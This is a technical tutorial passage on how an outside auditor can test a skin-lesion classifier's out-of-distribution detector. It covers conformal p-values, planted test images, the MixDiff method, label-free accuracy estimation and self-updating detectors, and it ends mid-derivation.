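An auditor can use benchmarks to list inputs worth testing. For a skin-lesion system, the list would include lesion types that differ from the known ones only in fine detail, ordinary images that could have two labels, and lesions marked with purple or black ink. If the provider's table contains just furniture, landscapes and other everyday photographs, it covers only the cases in which detectors usually do well.

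## Evidence from test inputs the auditor chooses

An auditor who can send inputs to the deployed system can measure its false alarm rate and miss rate instead of inferring them from tests of other classifiers. Both measurements apply only to the kinds of image the auditor sends, so choosing those images is much of the auditor's work.

### Building a reference set

Without the training data, the auditor can start from the provider's documentation of the system's intended use, such as a manual or regulatory filing. From this they list the lesion types, cameras, body sites, skin tones and age groups the system is meant to handle, and how common each is. They then collect images to match the list and ask a dermatologist to remove any that fall outside it.

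Cai, Jiang and colleagues note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) that whether covariate shift counts as out-of-distribution depends on the application, and the documentation may not specify this. If a manual mentions only "skin lesions", the auditor should get the provider to state in writing whether phone pictures count as out-of-distribution before the auditor sends any. Otherwise the provider could decide after seeing the results.

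The proportions of each image type in the test set also matter. Suppose a provider claims a 5% false alarm rate for a detector that flags 4% of dermatoscope images and 14% of phone pictures. If phone pictures make up 10% of the intended use, the claim is correct, since $0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 14\% = 5\%$. An auditor who collects equal numbers of both will measure 9% and wrongly reject the claim. One who collects only dermatoscope images will measure 4% and miss the higher rate on phone pictures. Reporting a separate rate for each group is safer, because a clinic can then work out the total for its own mix.

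Public image collections are convenient, but the provider may have trained on them. If so, the detector will probably flag them less often than new images of the same kind. Recent or unpublished images avoid this problem.

### Testing a stated 5% false alarm rate

Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 reference images and the detector flags 80. The estimated false alarm rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of

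$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} = 0.08 \pm 0.017$$

or about 6.3% to 9.7%. The interval excludes 5%, so the auditor can reject the claim for this reference set. If the true rate were 5%, fewer than one test in 10,000 would produce 80 or more flags.

The auditor can't reject the claim for the provider's own in-distribution data, which may contain a different mix of images. The provider may also have had bad luck when setting the threshold. A realised rate of 8% would be unremarkable if the provider set the threshold on about 100 images but not if it used 1,000, so the auditor should ask how many images it used.

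Small excesses over the claimed rate are hard to detect. If the true rate is 6%, a test with 1,000 images will usually fail to reject the 5% claim. The auditor needs about 3,900 images for an 80% chance of rejecting it, which may be expensive if they pay per query.

The interval also assumes that the images are independent. If the 1,000 images include five from each of 200 patients, and the detector always treats a patient's five images alike, the set contains only as much information as 200 independent images. The interval then widens to between 4.2% and 11.8%, and the auditor can no longer reject the claim. The auditor can avoid this problem by using one image per patient.

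### Conformal p-values

If the system returns a score, the auditor can also measure how unusual each new image's score is compared with the reference set. For $n$ reference images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the *conformal p-value* of a new image with score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose nine reference images have scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.0, and a new image scores 2.9. Two reference scores are at least that high, so $p = (1+2)/10 = 0.3$. An image that scores 5.2 gets $p = 1/10$, the lowest possible value with nine reference images. Flagging at $p \le 0.05$ requires at least 19 reference images, and flagging at $p \le 0.01$ requires at least 99.

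If the new image is in-distribution, then for any level $\alpha$

$$\Pr[p \le \alpha] \le \alpha$$

This holds for any scoring formula, however poor, as long as the reference images and the new image are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so in the example it has a one in ten chance of being the highest.

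Exchangeability fails if the new image comes from a different camera, or if the provider trained on the reference images but not on the new one. It also fails for consecutive measurements. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), each step a robot takes depends on the steps before it, so the method calibrates on whole trajectories instead of single steps. An auditor with several images per patient could likewise treat each patient as one unit.

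The probability that an image is out-of-distribution depends on the base rate and on how unfamiliar images score, as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the image is 97% likely to be out-of-distribution. The guarantee also doesn't cover misses, which are more likely when the score is weak, as Karzanov and Detyniecki note in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026).

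This guarantee, like the one for a provider's threshold, holds only on average over possible reference sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, split about 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 reference sets of 10,000. At a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, the 53 realised rates varied as the Beta distribution from the first section predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

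*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a correction for reference sets that are unrepresentative by chance. With 1,000 reference inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the corrected p-values are valid for at least 90% of reference sets. The same calculation limits the false alarm rate at all thresholds simultaneously, so an auditor can try many thresholds without invalidating the result. When Novello and colleagues applied such a correction to the *OpenOOD* benchmark at 99% confidence, AUROCs typically fell by one or two percentage points.

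An auditor may want to combine many p-values to test whether a batch contains any unfamiliar images. Standard methods can fail because p-values computed from the same reference set depend on one another (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). If that set happens to have low scores, every new image looks unusual. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. When there are three times as many new images as reference images, Fisher's test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time in large samples. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version that restores the intended rate.

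### When the reference set contains unfamiliar images

Even a careful auditor may leave some out-of-distribution images in the reference set. If the auditor counts every flag as a false alarm, correct flags on these images inflate the measured rate. Suppose the provider truthfully claims a false alarm rate of 5%, but 30 of the 1,000 reference images are out-of-distribution and the detector flags 27 of them. With about 48 flags on the other 970 images, the total is about 75, or 7.5%, and the auditor would wrongly reject the provider's claim.

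A dermatologist should therefore check the flagged images before the auditor reports a result. The auditor should mix in some unflagged images and hide which ones were flagged. Otherwise the dermatologist may be too ready to agree that a flagged image is unusual, which would make the false alarm rate look too low.

Contamination usually has the opposite effect on conformal p-values. If the 30 unfamiliar images have the highest scores, a 5% threshold leaves 50 reference images above it, and only 20 of them are ordinary. The actual false alarm rate is then $20/970$, or about 2.1%, and the test misses more unfamiliar images than it should. If the 30 images instead have very low scores, all 50 images above the threshold are ordinary and the rate is $50/970$, or 5.2%. A small amount of contamination can therefore lower the false alarm rate far below 5% but raise it only slightly above.

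Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this on six image tasks. The table shows the actual false alarm rates when the target was 1%.

| Share of reference set that is out-of-distribution | Nothing removed | Highest scores removed without checking | 50 highest scores checked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
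| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

At 5% contamination, a clean reference set would have detected almost twice as many unfamiliar images as the contaminated one. Removing the highest scores without looking at the images does not fix this, because it also removes ordinary images that happen to score high. Checking the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the out-of-distribution ones worked much better. Checking 50 random images instead and discarding the rest detected nothing, because the lowest possible p-value with 50 reference images is about 0.02, which is too high to count as a detection.

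### Planting unfamiliar images

To measure misses, the auditor sends images that the detector should flag. The simplest are images of *unknown classes*. Pictures of dogs and furniture are easy to find, but Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that classes close to the known ones are the more critical test. For a skin-lesion system, the close classes would be lesion types missing from the provider's list, with the diagnosis in each image confirmed by biopsy.

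Suppose the auditor sends $n$ such images and the detector flags them all. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of seeing no misses is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the detector misses none of 300 images, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. With one miss in $n$ images, the limit is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$. If only 20 images of a rare lesion type are available, the miss rate could be as high as 14% even if the detector misses none of them.

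This limit applies only to images from the source the auditor sampled. A detector that flags 300 random dog pictures could still miss every picture of a rare lesion. The limit also requires independent images, so 300 pictures of the same dog wouldn't be enough. The auditor should report the miss rate for each kind of image separately, because a combined rate depends on how many easy images they chose to include.

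*Graded corruptions* show how much an image must change before the detector flags it. The auditor takes ordinary lesion images, blurs them in several steps and sends every version. If the system also returns diagnoses, the auditor can compare flags with accuracy. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Blur | Correct diagnoses | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 5% |
| Mild | 83% | 6% |
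| Moderate | 58% | 12% |
| Severe | 35% | 80% |

Here the detector works well on severe blur but flags few of the moderately blurred images, 42% of which the classifier gets wrong. A mildly blurred lesion is arguably still in-distribution, so the auditor should decide before the test how much blur counts as out-of-distribution. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) warn in *phepy* that artificial out-of-distribution inputs can overlap with real in-distribution ones. If the auditor counts such inputs as misses, the miss rate will be too high.

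*Matched pairs* isolate the effect of one attribute. The auditor sends two versions of each image that differ only in that attribute, much as Anthony and colleagues did when they recoloured the charts in skin images. Suppose the auditor adds purple ink to 200 lesion images. The detector flags 18 of them only with the ink and 4 only without it, and makes the same decision on both versions of the other 178. If ink made no difference, the 22 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The ink therefore has an effect, although the detector still misses most of the inked images.

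Pairing removes differences between patients, but editing can leave traces in the image. To check for this, the auditor can make the same edit in the colour of the surrounding skin. For some attributes they can avoid editing, for instance by photographing the same lesion with a phone and a dermatoscope.

Planted images should also resemble ordinary traffic, because a provider could treat recognisable test queries differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit method designed to withstand this risk.

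### MixDiff, a detector that needs only outputs

An auditor can't plant kinds of image that they haven't thought of. To find these, they can run a second detector over a large collection and look for images that the provider's detector may have missed. The second detector has to work with what the provider's system returns. According to Zhang and colleagues, most commercial services return class probabilities and often hide the logits to make the model harder to copy.

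Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, designed a method called MixDiff for this situation. Their idea is that a misleading feature is more fragile than a real one. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a picture of a train as a bus. When they blended the picture with one of a camel, the evidence for "bus" weakened much more than it did in a real picture of a bus. MixDiff uses this difference as follows:

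1. Send the target image $x$ and record the predicted class.
2. Take several reference images of that class.
3. Blend the target with an unrelated auxiliary image $a$, giving $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)a$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.
4. Blend each reference image with the same auxiliary image in the same proportion.
5. Send the blended images, average the outputs for the reference blends, and compute an ordinary score such as entropy for the target blend and for this average.
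6. Subtract the reference score from the target score, and average the difference over $N$ auxiliary images and $R$ blending proportions.
7. Multiply this average by a constant $\gamma$ and add it to the target's original score.

Suppose a picture of a dog and one of a real melanoma both get the diagnosis "melanoma" with an entropy of 0.30, so entropy alone can't separate them. After blending, the entropy is 0.95 for the dog, 0.58 for the melanoma and 0.55 for the reference melanomas. With $\gamma = 2$, the dog's final score is $0.30 + 2 \times 0.40 = 1.10$, and the melanoma's is $0.30 + 2 \times 0.03 = 0.36$.

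Lee and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier with two classes, there exists an auxiliary image that reveals when the classifier is overconfident about an unfamiliar input. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that image, so MixDiff averages over several auxiliary images.

The evaluation used CLIP as the classifier on five tasks built from collections of small photographs, with some classes treated as known and the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives average AUROCs for each level of access.

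| What the system returns | Score | AUROC without MixDiff | AUROC with MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | none | 0.498 (random scores) | 0.632 |
| Class probabilities | maximum softmax | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| Class probabilities | entropy | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| Logits | maximum logit | 0.888 | 0.893 |
| Logits | energy | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Last-layer features | entropy | 0.891 | 0.900 |

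The gains are consistent but small. With only the predicted class, MixDiff makes detection possible but not good. With the model's output probabilities, it does almost as well as with the network's features, so an auditor loses little by not seeing inside the model. On text, where Lee and colleagues joined two sentences instead of blending images, adding MixDiff to entropy raised the average AUROC from 0.894 to 0.899.

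MixDiff's gain depends on the comparison with similar reference images. The gain disappeared when Lee and colleagues left out the comparison or used reference images of random classes. MixDiff also helped more when the classifier misclassified many familiar images. When the classifier had misclassified every familiar image in the test, MixDiff raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72.

MixDiff hardly helps at a high detection rate. On the CIFAR-100 task, an entropy detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images also flagged 58.8% of familiar ones, and adding MixDiff lowered this only to 58.4%. Lee and colleagues tested only semantic shift, so their results don't show whether the method would detect ink marks or a new camera.

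MixDiff can need many queries. The main experiments used 14 auxiliary images and 7 proportions, or 98 extra queries per target image. The reference blends took another 1,470 queries per class, though an auditor who keeps the auxiliary images fixed runs these only once. Checking 1,000 images for a system with eight lesion types would take about 111,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, however, two extra queries per target were enough for some improvement.

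### Later methods

More recent perturbation methods use the same kind of instability but need more access to the model. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) use gradients, as ODIN's pixel step does, to search around each image for the small change that lowers confidence most. Confidence falls more easily on unfamiliar inputs. *AdaSCALE* (2025) measures how much the largest feature values shift when the image changes slightly, and needs both gradients and features.

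An auditor can also use a detector that never queries the audited system. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced UFCOD, which uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) and about 100 reference images. UFCOD adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and has the model predict the noise at each level. It then compares the total size of the predictions, and how sharply they change between levels, with the same two measurements for the reference images. The diffusion model needs no retraining for a new kind of image.

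UFCOD averaged an AUROC of 0.937 over 12 pairs of image collections, but scored only 0.547 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 unfamiliar. These two collections are similar, as both contain small photographs of everyday things, so an auditor shouldn't expect UFCOD to recognise a rare lesion among common ones.

### Using disagreements between two detectors

An auditor can set the second detector's threshold with conformal p-values from a reference set, which avoids the difficulties of setting it on an unlabelled production stream. The images used to set the threshold must be separate from those that MixDiff uses for comparison. A threshold set this way controls the second detector's false alarm rate on images like those in the reference set. The detector's miss rate remains unknown, and its score is not a probability, so the auditor can't grade the provider as if the detector's decisions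 were correct.

Disagreements between the detectors are still a good guide to which images a person should inspect. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 images, of which 100 are out-of-distribution, and both detectors have a 5% false alarm rate. The provider's detector catches 60 of the 100 and passes the other 40 along with 9,405 ordinary images. If the second detector catches half of those 40 and its false alarms are independent of the provider's, it flags about 490 of the images that the provider's detector passed. About 4% of these are misses, compared with 0.4% of all the images that passed, so a dermatologist who starts with them finds misses about ten times faster. Images that only the provider's detector flags are also worth checking for false alarms.

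Lee and colleagues found that MixDiff scores correlate only weakly with other scores, which makes such disagreements more informative. But MixDiff relies on the same classifier as the provider's detector. If the classifier's features don't distinguish a rare lesion from a common one, blending won't reveal the difference, and both detectors will accept the rare lesion. In the example, both detectors accept 20 of the 40 missed images, and the auditor couldn't infer that number from the pattern of disagreements.

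## Evidence from unlabelled production inputs

Planted images show how a detector handles the cases an auditor thought of. The images a clinic submits in its ordinary work also include unexpected cases, in their real proportions. A clinic may be willing to share these images and the system's outputs, but nobody has recorded which images are out-of-distribution or which diagnoses are right.

### What the flag rate shows

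The *flag rate* $f$ is the share of production inputs that the detector flags. It combines correct flags with false alarms:

$$f = \pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false alarm rate}$$

Suppose a detector with a stated false alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of a clinic's images. The stated rate may be correct, since the detector would flag about 8% if 3.5% of the images were out-of-distribution and it detected 90% of those. But the clinic may also have no out-of-distribution images, in which case the false alarm rate is 8%.

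The auditor can narrow this down by assuming an upper limit $\pi_{\max}$ on the base rate. Since the detection rate lies somewhere between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{f-\pi_{\max}}{1-\pi_{\max}} \;\le\; \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \frac{f}{1-\pi_{\max}}$$

Suppose the staff of one clinic are sure that at most 10% of their images are out-of-distribution, and the detector flags 152 of 4,000 images, or 3.8%. With 95% confidence, the true flag rate is at most 4.3%, so the false alarm rate is at most 4.8% and the 5% claim holds. At a second clinic, at most 2% of images are out-of-distribution, and the detector flags 380 of 4,000, or 9.5%. With the same confidence, the true flag rate is at least 8.7% and the false alarm rate at least 6.9%, so the claim fails. Both calculations assume the images are independent, for example one per patient.

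A lower limit on the base rate of out-of-distribution inputs can refute a claim about how many of them a detector misses. If at least 3% of images are out-of-distribution and the detector flags only 1% of all images, it catches at most a third of the out-of-distribution ones.

A detector's stated out-of-distribution probabilities allow a similar check, because if they are calibrated, their average over the stream equals the base rate. If they average 20% at a clinic where at most 5% of images are out-of-distribution, they are miscalibrated. An average of 3% wouldn't show that they are calibrated, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

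### Testing whether the stream has changed

With scores, an auditor can also compare production inputs with a reference set. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests on a whole window of inputs from out-of-distribution scores, which judge each input separately. A common window test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

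$$D = \max_s \bigl|F_{\text{reference}}(s) - F_{\text{production}}(s)\bigr|$$

If both sets contain 1,000 images from the same source, $D$ exceeds 0.061 only about 5% of the time.

This test is good at finding small changes that affect every image but bad at finding rare outliers. If scores are normally distributed and a new camera raises each one by 0.2 standard deviations, the true gap is 0.08, which the test will probably detect. If 1% of the images become out-of-distribution, the true gap is at most 0.01, even if they all score higher than any lesion. The auditor would need about 37,000 images in each set for a gap of 0.01 to be significant.

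An auditor who has the images can instead train a classifier to tell reference images from production images. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) traces this *classifier two-sample test* to a 2017 paper by David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab. If the two sources are the same, the classifier should be right on about half of the images held out from its training. With 1,000 such images, half from each source, an accuracy above about 53% is evidence of a difference. The test can detect changes that don't affect the distribution of detector scores.

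A statistically significant difference may still be harmless. A new camera might change every image slightly without affecting a single diagnosis. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, proposes raising an alert only when a distribution test finds a significant difference and a second signal, meant to track harm, is also high. Requiring both can't increase the false alarm rate, but harmful changes that the distribution test misses still go undetected. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists other recent attempts to separate harmful from harmless shifts, including one that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors.

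### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many of these are attempts to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. Such an estimate is relevant to confidence calibration, but it doesn't measure the detector's false alarms or misses.

The simplest estimate is the average confidence. If the top probabilities average 84%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so in practice an auditor first corrects the estimate using labelled reference images. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of these, with an average confidence of 90%. There are three common corrections:

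- *Difference of confidences* subtracts the 10-point gap, which gives 74% for the production images.
- *Temperature scaling* divides the logits by the temperature that brings average confidence on the reference images down to 80%, and then averages the production confidences at that temperature.
- *Average thresholded confidence* finds the confidence that 80% of reference images exceed, say 0.70, and uses the share of production images above it. If 31% of production images fall below 0.70, the estimate is 69%.

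All three assume that confidence relates to correctness in the same way in both sets, and unfamiliar images can break this assumption. Suppose a tenth of the stream consists of dog pictures with confidences above 0.70, and the classifier is right on 80% of the rest. Thresholding might count every dog picture as a correct diagnosis and estimate 82% accuracy, when the true accuracy is 72%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested such estimates on skin lesions. They trained a seven-class classifier on the HAM10000 collection and estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. Their method, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The table gives the average gap between estimated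 and true accuracy, in percentage points, for scores based on the top probability.

| Estimate | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.8 | – |
| Difference of confidences | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then thresholding | 6.9 | 4.7 |

A combination of three estimates reduced the gap to 3.9 points. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose a different combination for each task, which may make this result look better than it is. The method was much worse at estimating precision, the share of diagnoses of a given condition that are correct. Its average error was 24 points across three classification tasks, including the skin lesion task. An auditor therefore shouldn't use it to estimate how many melanoma diagnoses would lead to unnecessary biopsies.

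MOVAL needs logits and a labelled validation set, with about 60 images per class for stable results. It is intended for changes in how a clinic takes its images, and works best when the patient mix, the meaning of the labels and preferably the class proportions stay the same. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues state that accuracy on unlabelled data is "not identifiable in general" without such assumptions. They suggest computing the estimate from several confidence scores, such as top probability, entropy and energy, and having people review images when the results disagree.

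### Worst-case bounds and outside models

An auditor who wants to support a claim like "accuracy is at least 70%" needs an estimate that rarely comes out too high. One approach is to look for the worst case that still fits the reference data. The auditor trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the audited one on reference images and disagree with it as often as possible on production images. If $D$ is the share of images on which the two disagree, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

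$$\text{error}_{\text{prod}} \le \text{error}_{\text{ref}} + D_{\text{prod}} - D_{\text{ref}} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{ref}}+4n_{\text{prod}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{ref}}\,n_{\text{prod}}}}$$

The true labels are one possible critic, and the classifier's disagreement with them is its error. The bound holds if the classifier's disagreement with the trained critic rises from reference to production images by at least as much as its disagreement with the true labels does. Suppose the classifier's error on reference images is 15%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of those images and 25% of production images. With 1,000 images of each kind and $\delta = 1\%$, the last term is 10.7 points, so the error on production images is at most 46% and the accuracy at least 54%.

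Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed in *ODD* that this critic is too pessimistic when some production images look just like reference images, because its training then rewards both agreement and disagreement on them. They train a third classifier to tell production images from reference images and give less weight to disagreement on production images that resemble the reference set. This adds the assumption that, where the two kinds of image overlap, the audited classifier makes no more errors in production than on the reference set.

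The table compares methods on datasets with natural and artificial shifts. It leaves out classifiers trained to make the two kinds of image look alike.

| Method | Average error, in points | Estimates at or below the true accuracy | Average excess when too high, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% | 12.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
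| Earlier critic, using logits | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| ODD, using logits | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

Thresholded confidence gave the estimates closest to the true accuracy, but 71% of them were too high. ODD's estimates were usually at or below the true accuracy, but 7% were above it when its formula allowed 1%, so its assumptions don't always hold. For the classifiers left out of the table, which were trained differently, only 73% of ODD's estimates were at or below the true accuracy. An outsider may not know which kind of training a provider used.

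Another approach gets a second opinion from an outside model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, call their method FRAP. It uses the class probabilities of the audited classifier and CLIP, the image-and-text model:

1. Choose a temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities on the production images as close as possible to the classifier's.
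2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the products.
4. On labelled validation images, find the threshold below which the share of these sums equals the classifier's error rate. The share of production images below the same threshold is the estimated error.

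For example, if the classifier gives two lesion types 80% and 20% and CLIP gives them 40% and 60%, the averaged probabilities are 63% and 37% and the sum is 0.58. If CLIP had agreed with the classifier exactly, the sum would have been 0.68. With a threshold of 0.6, FRAP counts only the first case as an error.

Over 18 test sets, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next best method, and it did best on six. On new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, its error was 2.1 points against 7.0 for the best competitor, but on handwritten digits it was 12.4 against only 2.0 for average confidence. Replacing CLIP's output with random numbers raised FRAP's average error only to 8.1 points, so much of its accuracy seems to come from the audited classifier and the threshold. CLIP may also add little on skin lesions if it can't tell them apart. The method assumes that every production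 image belongs to a known class.

Some audits only need to establish whether accuracy has dropped by more than an agreed margin. *Suitability Filter* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test that keeps the false positive rate at a chosen level under stated conditions. On one collection of satellite images, the test detected drops of more than 3% with 100% accuracy.

### The same shift can have different causes

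An estimate can go wrong if the auditor misjudges what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a software fault replaces some listening counts with zero, in which case the drop is not evidence that they will leave.

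Leest and colleagues compared two estimators of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the new ones, which treats the shift as a change in the subscribers. *Optimal transport* changes the reference cases' recorded values but keeps their labels, which treats the shift as a fault in the records. The table gives each estimator's average error.

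| Actual cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fault in the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked only when its assumption was right, and when both causes were present, assuming no change worked better. A skin clinic could face the same ambiguity if its images become redder, either because more patients have inflamed skin or because someone changed a camera setting. The clinic might be able to identify the cause from its maintenance records, but may not be able to from the images alone.

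Audits of confidence calibration face a related problem, because they test whether confidence still matches accuracy, while the confidence-based estimates assume that some such relationship has carried over. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) studies this for networks that classify linked items, such as papers in a citation network. In its simplified model, a shift multiplies the log-odds of being right by a single number $\kappa$. If $\kappa = 0.5$, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, and dividing the logits by 2 restores calibration.

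Finding $\kappa$ requires only the accuracy on the shifted data. Bahi's label-free version halved the calibration gap on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets. A temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration on all five, so the unreliability came from not knowing the accuracy.

### Stale thresholds

Accuracy estimates don't show whether the detector's threshold still works. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this in 96 settings, each combining a network with an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution collection of photographs, texts or scanned documents. He used a nearest-neighbour detector and set its threshold on training data, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. The rate on new in-distribution inputs averaged 19.4%. When he set the threshold on held-out inputs of the same kind instead, the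 rate was 10.0%.

Balachandran attributes the excess false alarms to drift between the training and test data, but in collections such as CIFAR-10 both come from the same source. Much of the excess there probably comes from setting the nearest-neighbour threshold on the network's own training images, which is known to make it too low. An auditor who finds twice the stated false alarm rate should therefore ask which images the provider used to set the threshold before concluding that the clinic's patients or cameras have changed.

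Simple corrections to the training scores didn't close the gap. Shifting the mean of the features closed none of it. Correcting both the mean and the variance closed about 75% when Balachandran took them from the true test data, but only about 38% when he estimated them from the stream.

### How self-updating detectors can collapse

If a provider lets the detector learn from the stream to avoid stale thresholds, the detector can reinforce its own errors. Balachandran tested detectors that store suspected outliers, add a fixed share of each batch to the stored set, and give higher scores to inputs that resemble those in the set. Even when a batch contains only ordinary lesions, the detector adds the most unusual of them. Similar lesions then get higher scores, which makes the detector more likely to add them too.

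Let $\rho$ be the share of the memory that consists of ordinary inputs. Balachandran found that the share of ordinary inputs among new additions was close to a straight line, $c + b\rho$. The memory stops changing when the two shares are equal, which for $b < 1$ gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{c}{1-b}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The values of $c$ and $b$ depend on the base rate. The last column below follows from the formula.

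| Base rate | $c$ | $b$ | Ordinary inputs in the outlier memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The memory is thus worst when outliers are rare, as they usually are in a clinic. It also fills with ordinary inputs sooner when outliers arrive in bursts, because many batches contain none. In streams with bursts and base rates of at most 10%, these detectors lost an average of 0.163 in AUROC compared with versions that never updated. The loss was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. At a base rate of 1%, updating harmed the detector in all 96 settings. Detectors that kept a memory of ordinary inputs lost only 0.026.

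The collapse can be hard to notice because the affected detectors flagged almost nothing, which a clinic could mistake for a fall in false alarms. An auditor who can assume a minimum base rate of out-of-distribution inputs can detect the problem from the flag rate.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, selects inputs for the memory by comparing each one with a fixed set of in-distribution inputs, without using the memory's existing contents. It adds an input only if its conformal p-value is very low, below about 0.006 in his experiments. Ordinary inputs then made up at most 11.1% of the memory, and the false alarm rate averaged 5.6% at a target of 10%. But the memory didn't improve detection, so a provider could have left it out.

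Updating a detector can help when conditions change for all inputs at once. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs undergo the same changes, such as different weather. Detectors that relied on training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. On ImageNet, the paper's self-updating detector, DART, did at least 9 percentage points better than existing methods under such shifts and 5 points better without them. A provider's claim that its detector adapts therefore counts neither for nor against the detector until someone tests it on a stream like the clinic's.

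### Two worlds with the same stream

An auditor can't always distinguish a rise in false alarms from the arrival of outliers, even with a perfect analysis of an unlimited stream of unlabelled inputs. Balachandran proves this by constructing two scenarios, one of each kind, that produce the same scores.

For example, a detector that originally flagged 10% of ordinary lesions might receive 10,000 images. In world B, 9,500 of these are ordinary lesions with unchanged scores, and 500 are outliers whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the highest-scoring tenth of lesions. The original threshold flags 950 lesions and all 500 outliers, 1,450 images in total. In world A there are no outliers, but the lesions have changed so that their scores have the same distribution as all 10,000 scores in world B. The threshold again flags 1,450 images, all of them false alarms.

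The provider's claim of a 10% false alarm rate is true in world B but false in world A, where the rate is 14.5%. The scores and flags are the same in both worlds, so no test that uses only scores and flags can distinguish the two.

The same construction limits any rule that adjusts the threshold without labels. Let $\alpha$ be the highest permitted false alarm rate, $P$ the original distribution of ordinary scores, and $Q$ the distribution of ordinary scores above the original threshold. Both worlds have the score distribution $(1-\pi)P + \pi Q$, so the rule must choose the same threshold in both. Suppose a share $q$ of $Q$ exceeds that threshold.

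1. In world B, $q$ is the detection rate, because the outliers follow $Q$.
2. A share $\alpha q$ of $P$ exceeds the new threshold, provided that it is no lower than the original one.
3. In world A, every flag is a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is $(1-\pi)\alpha q + \pi q$.
4. Keeping this rate at or below $\alpha$ requires

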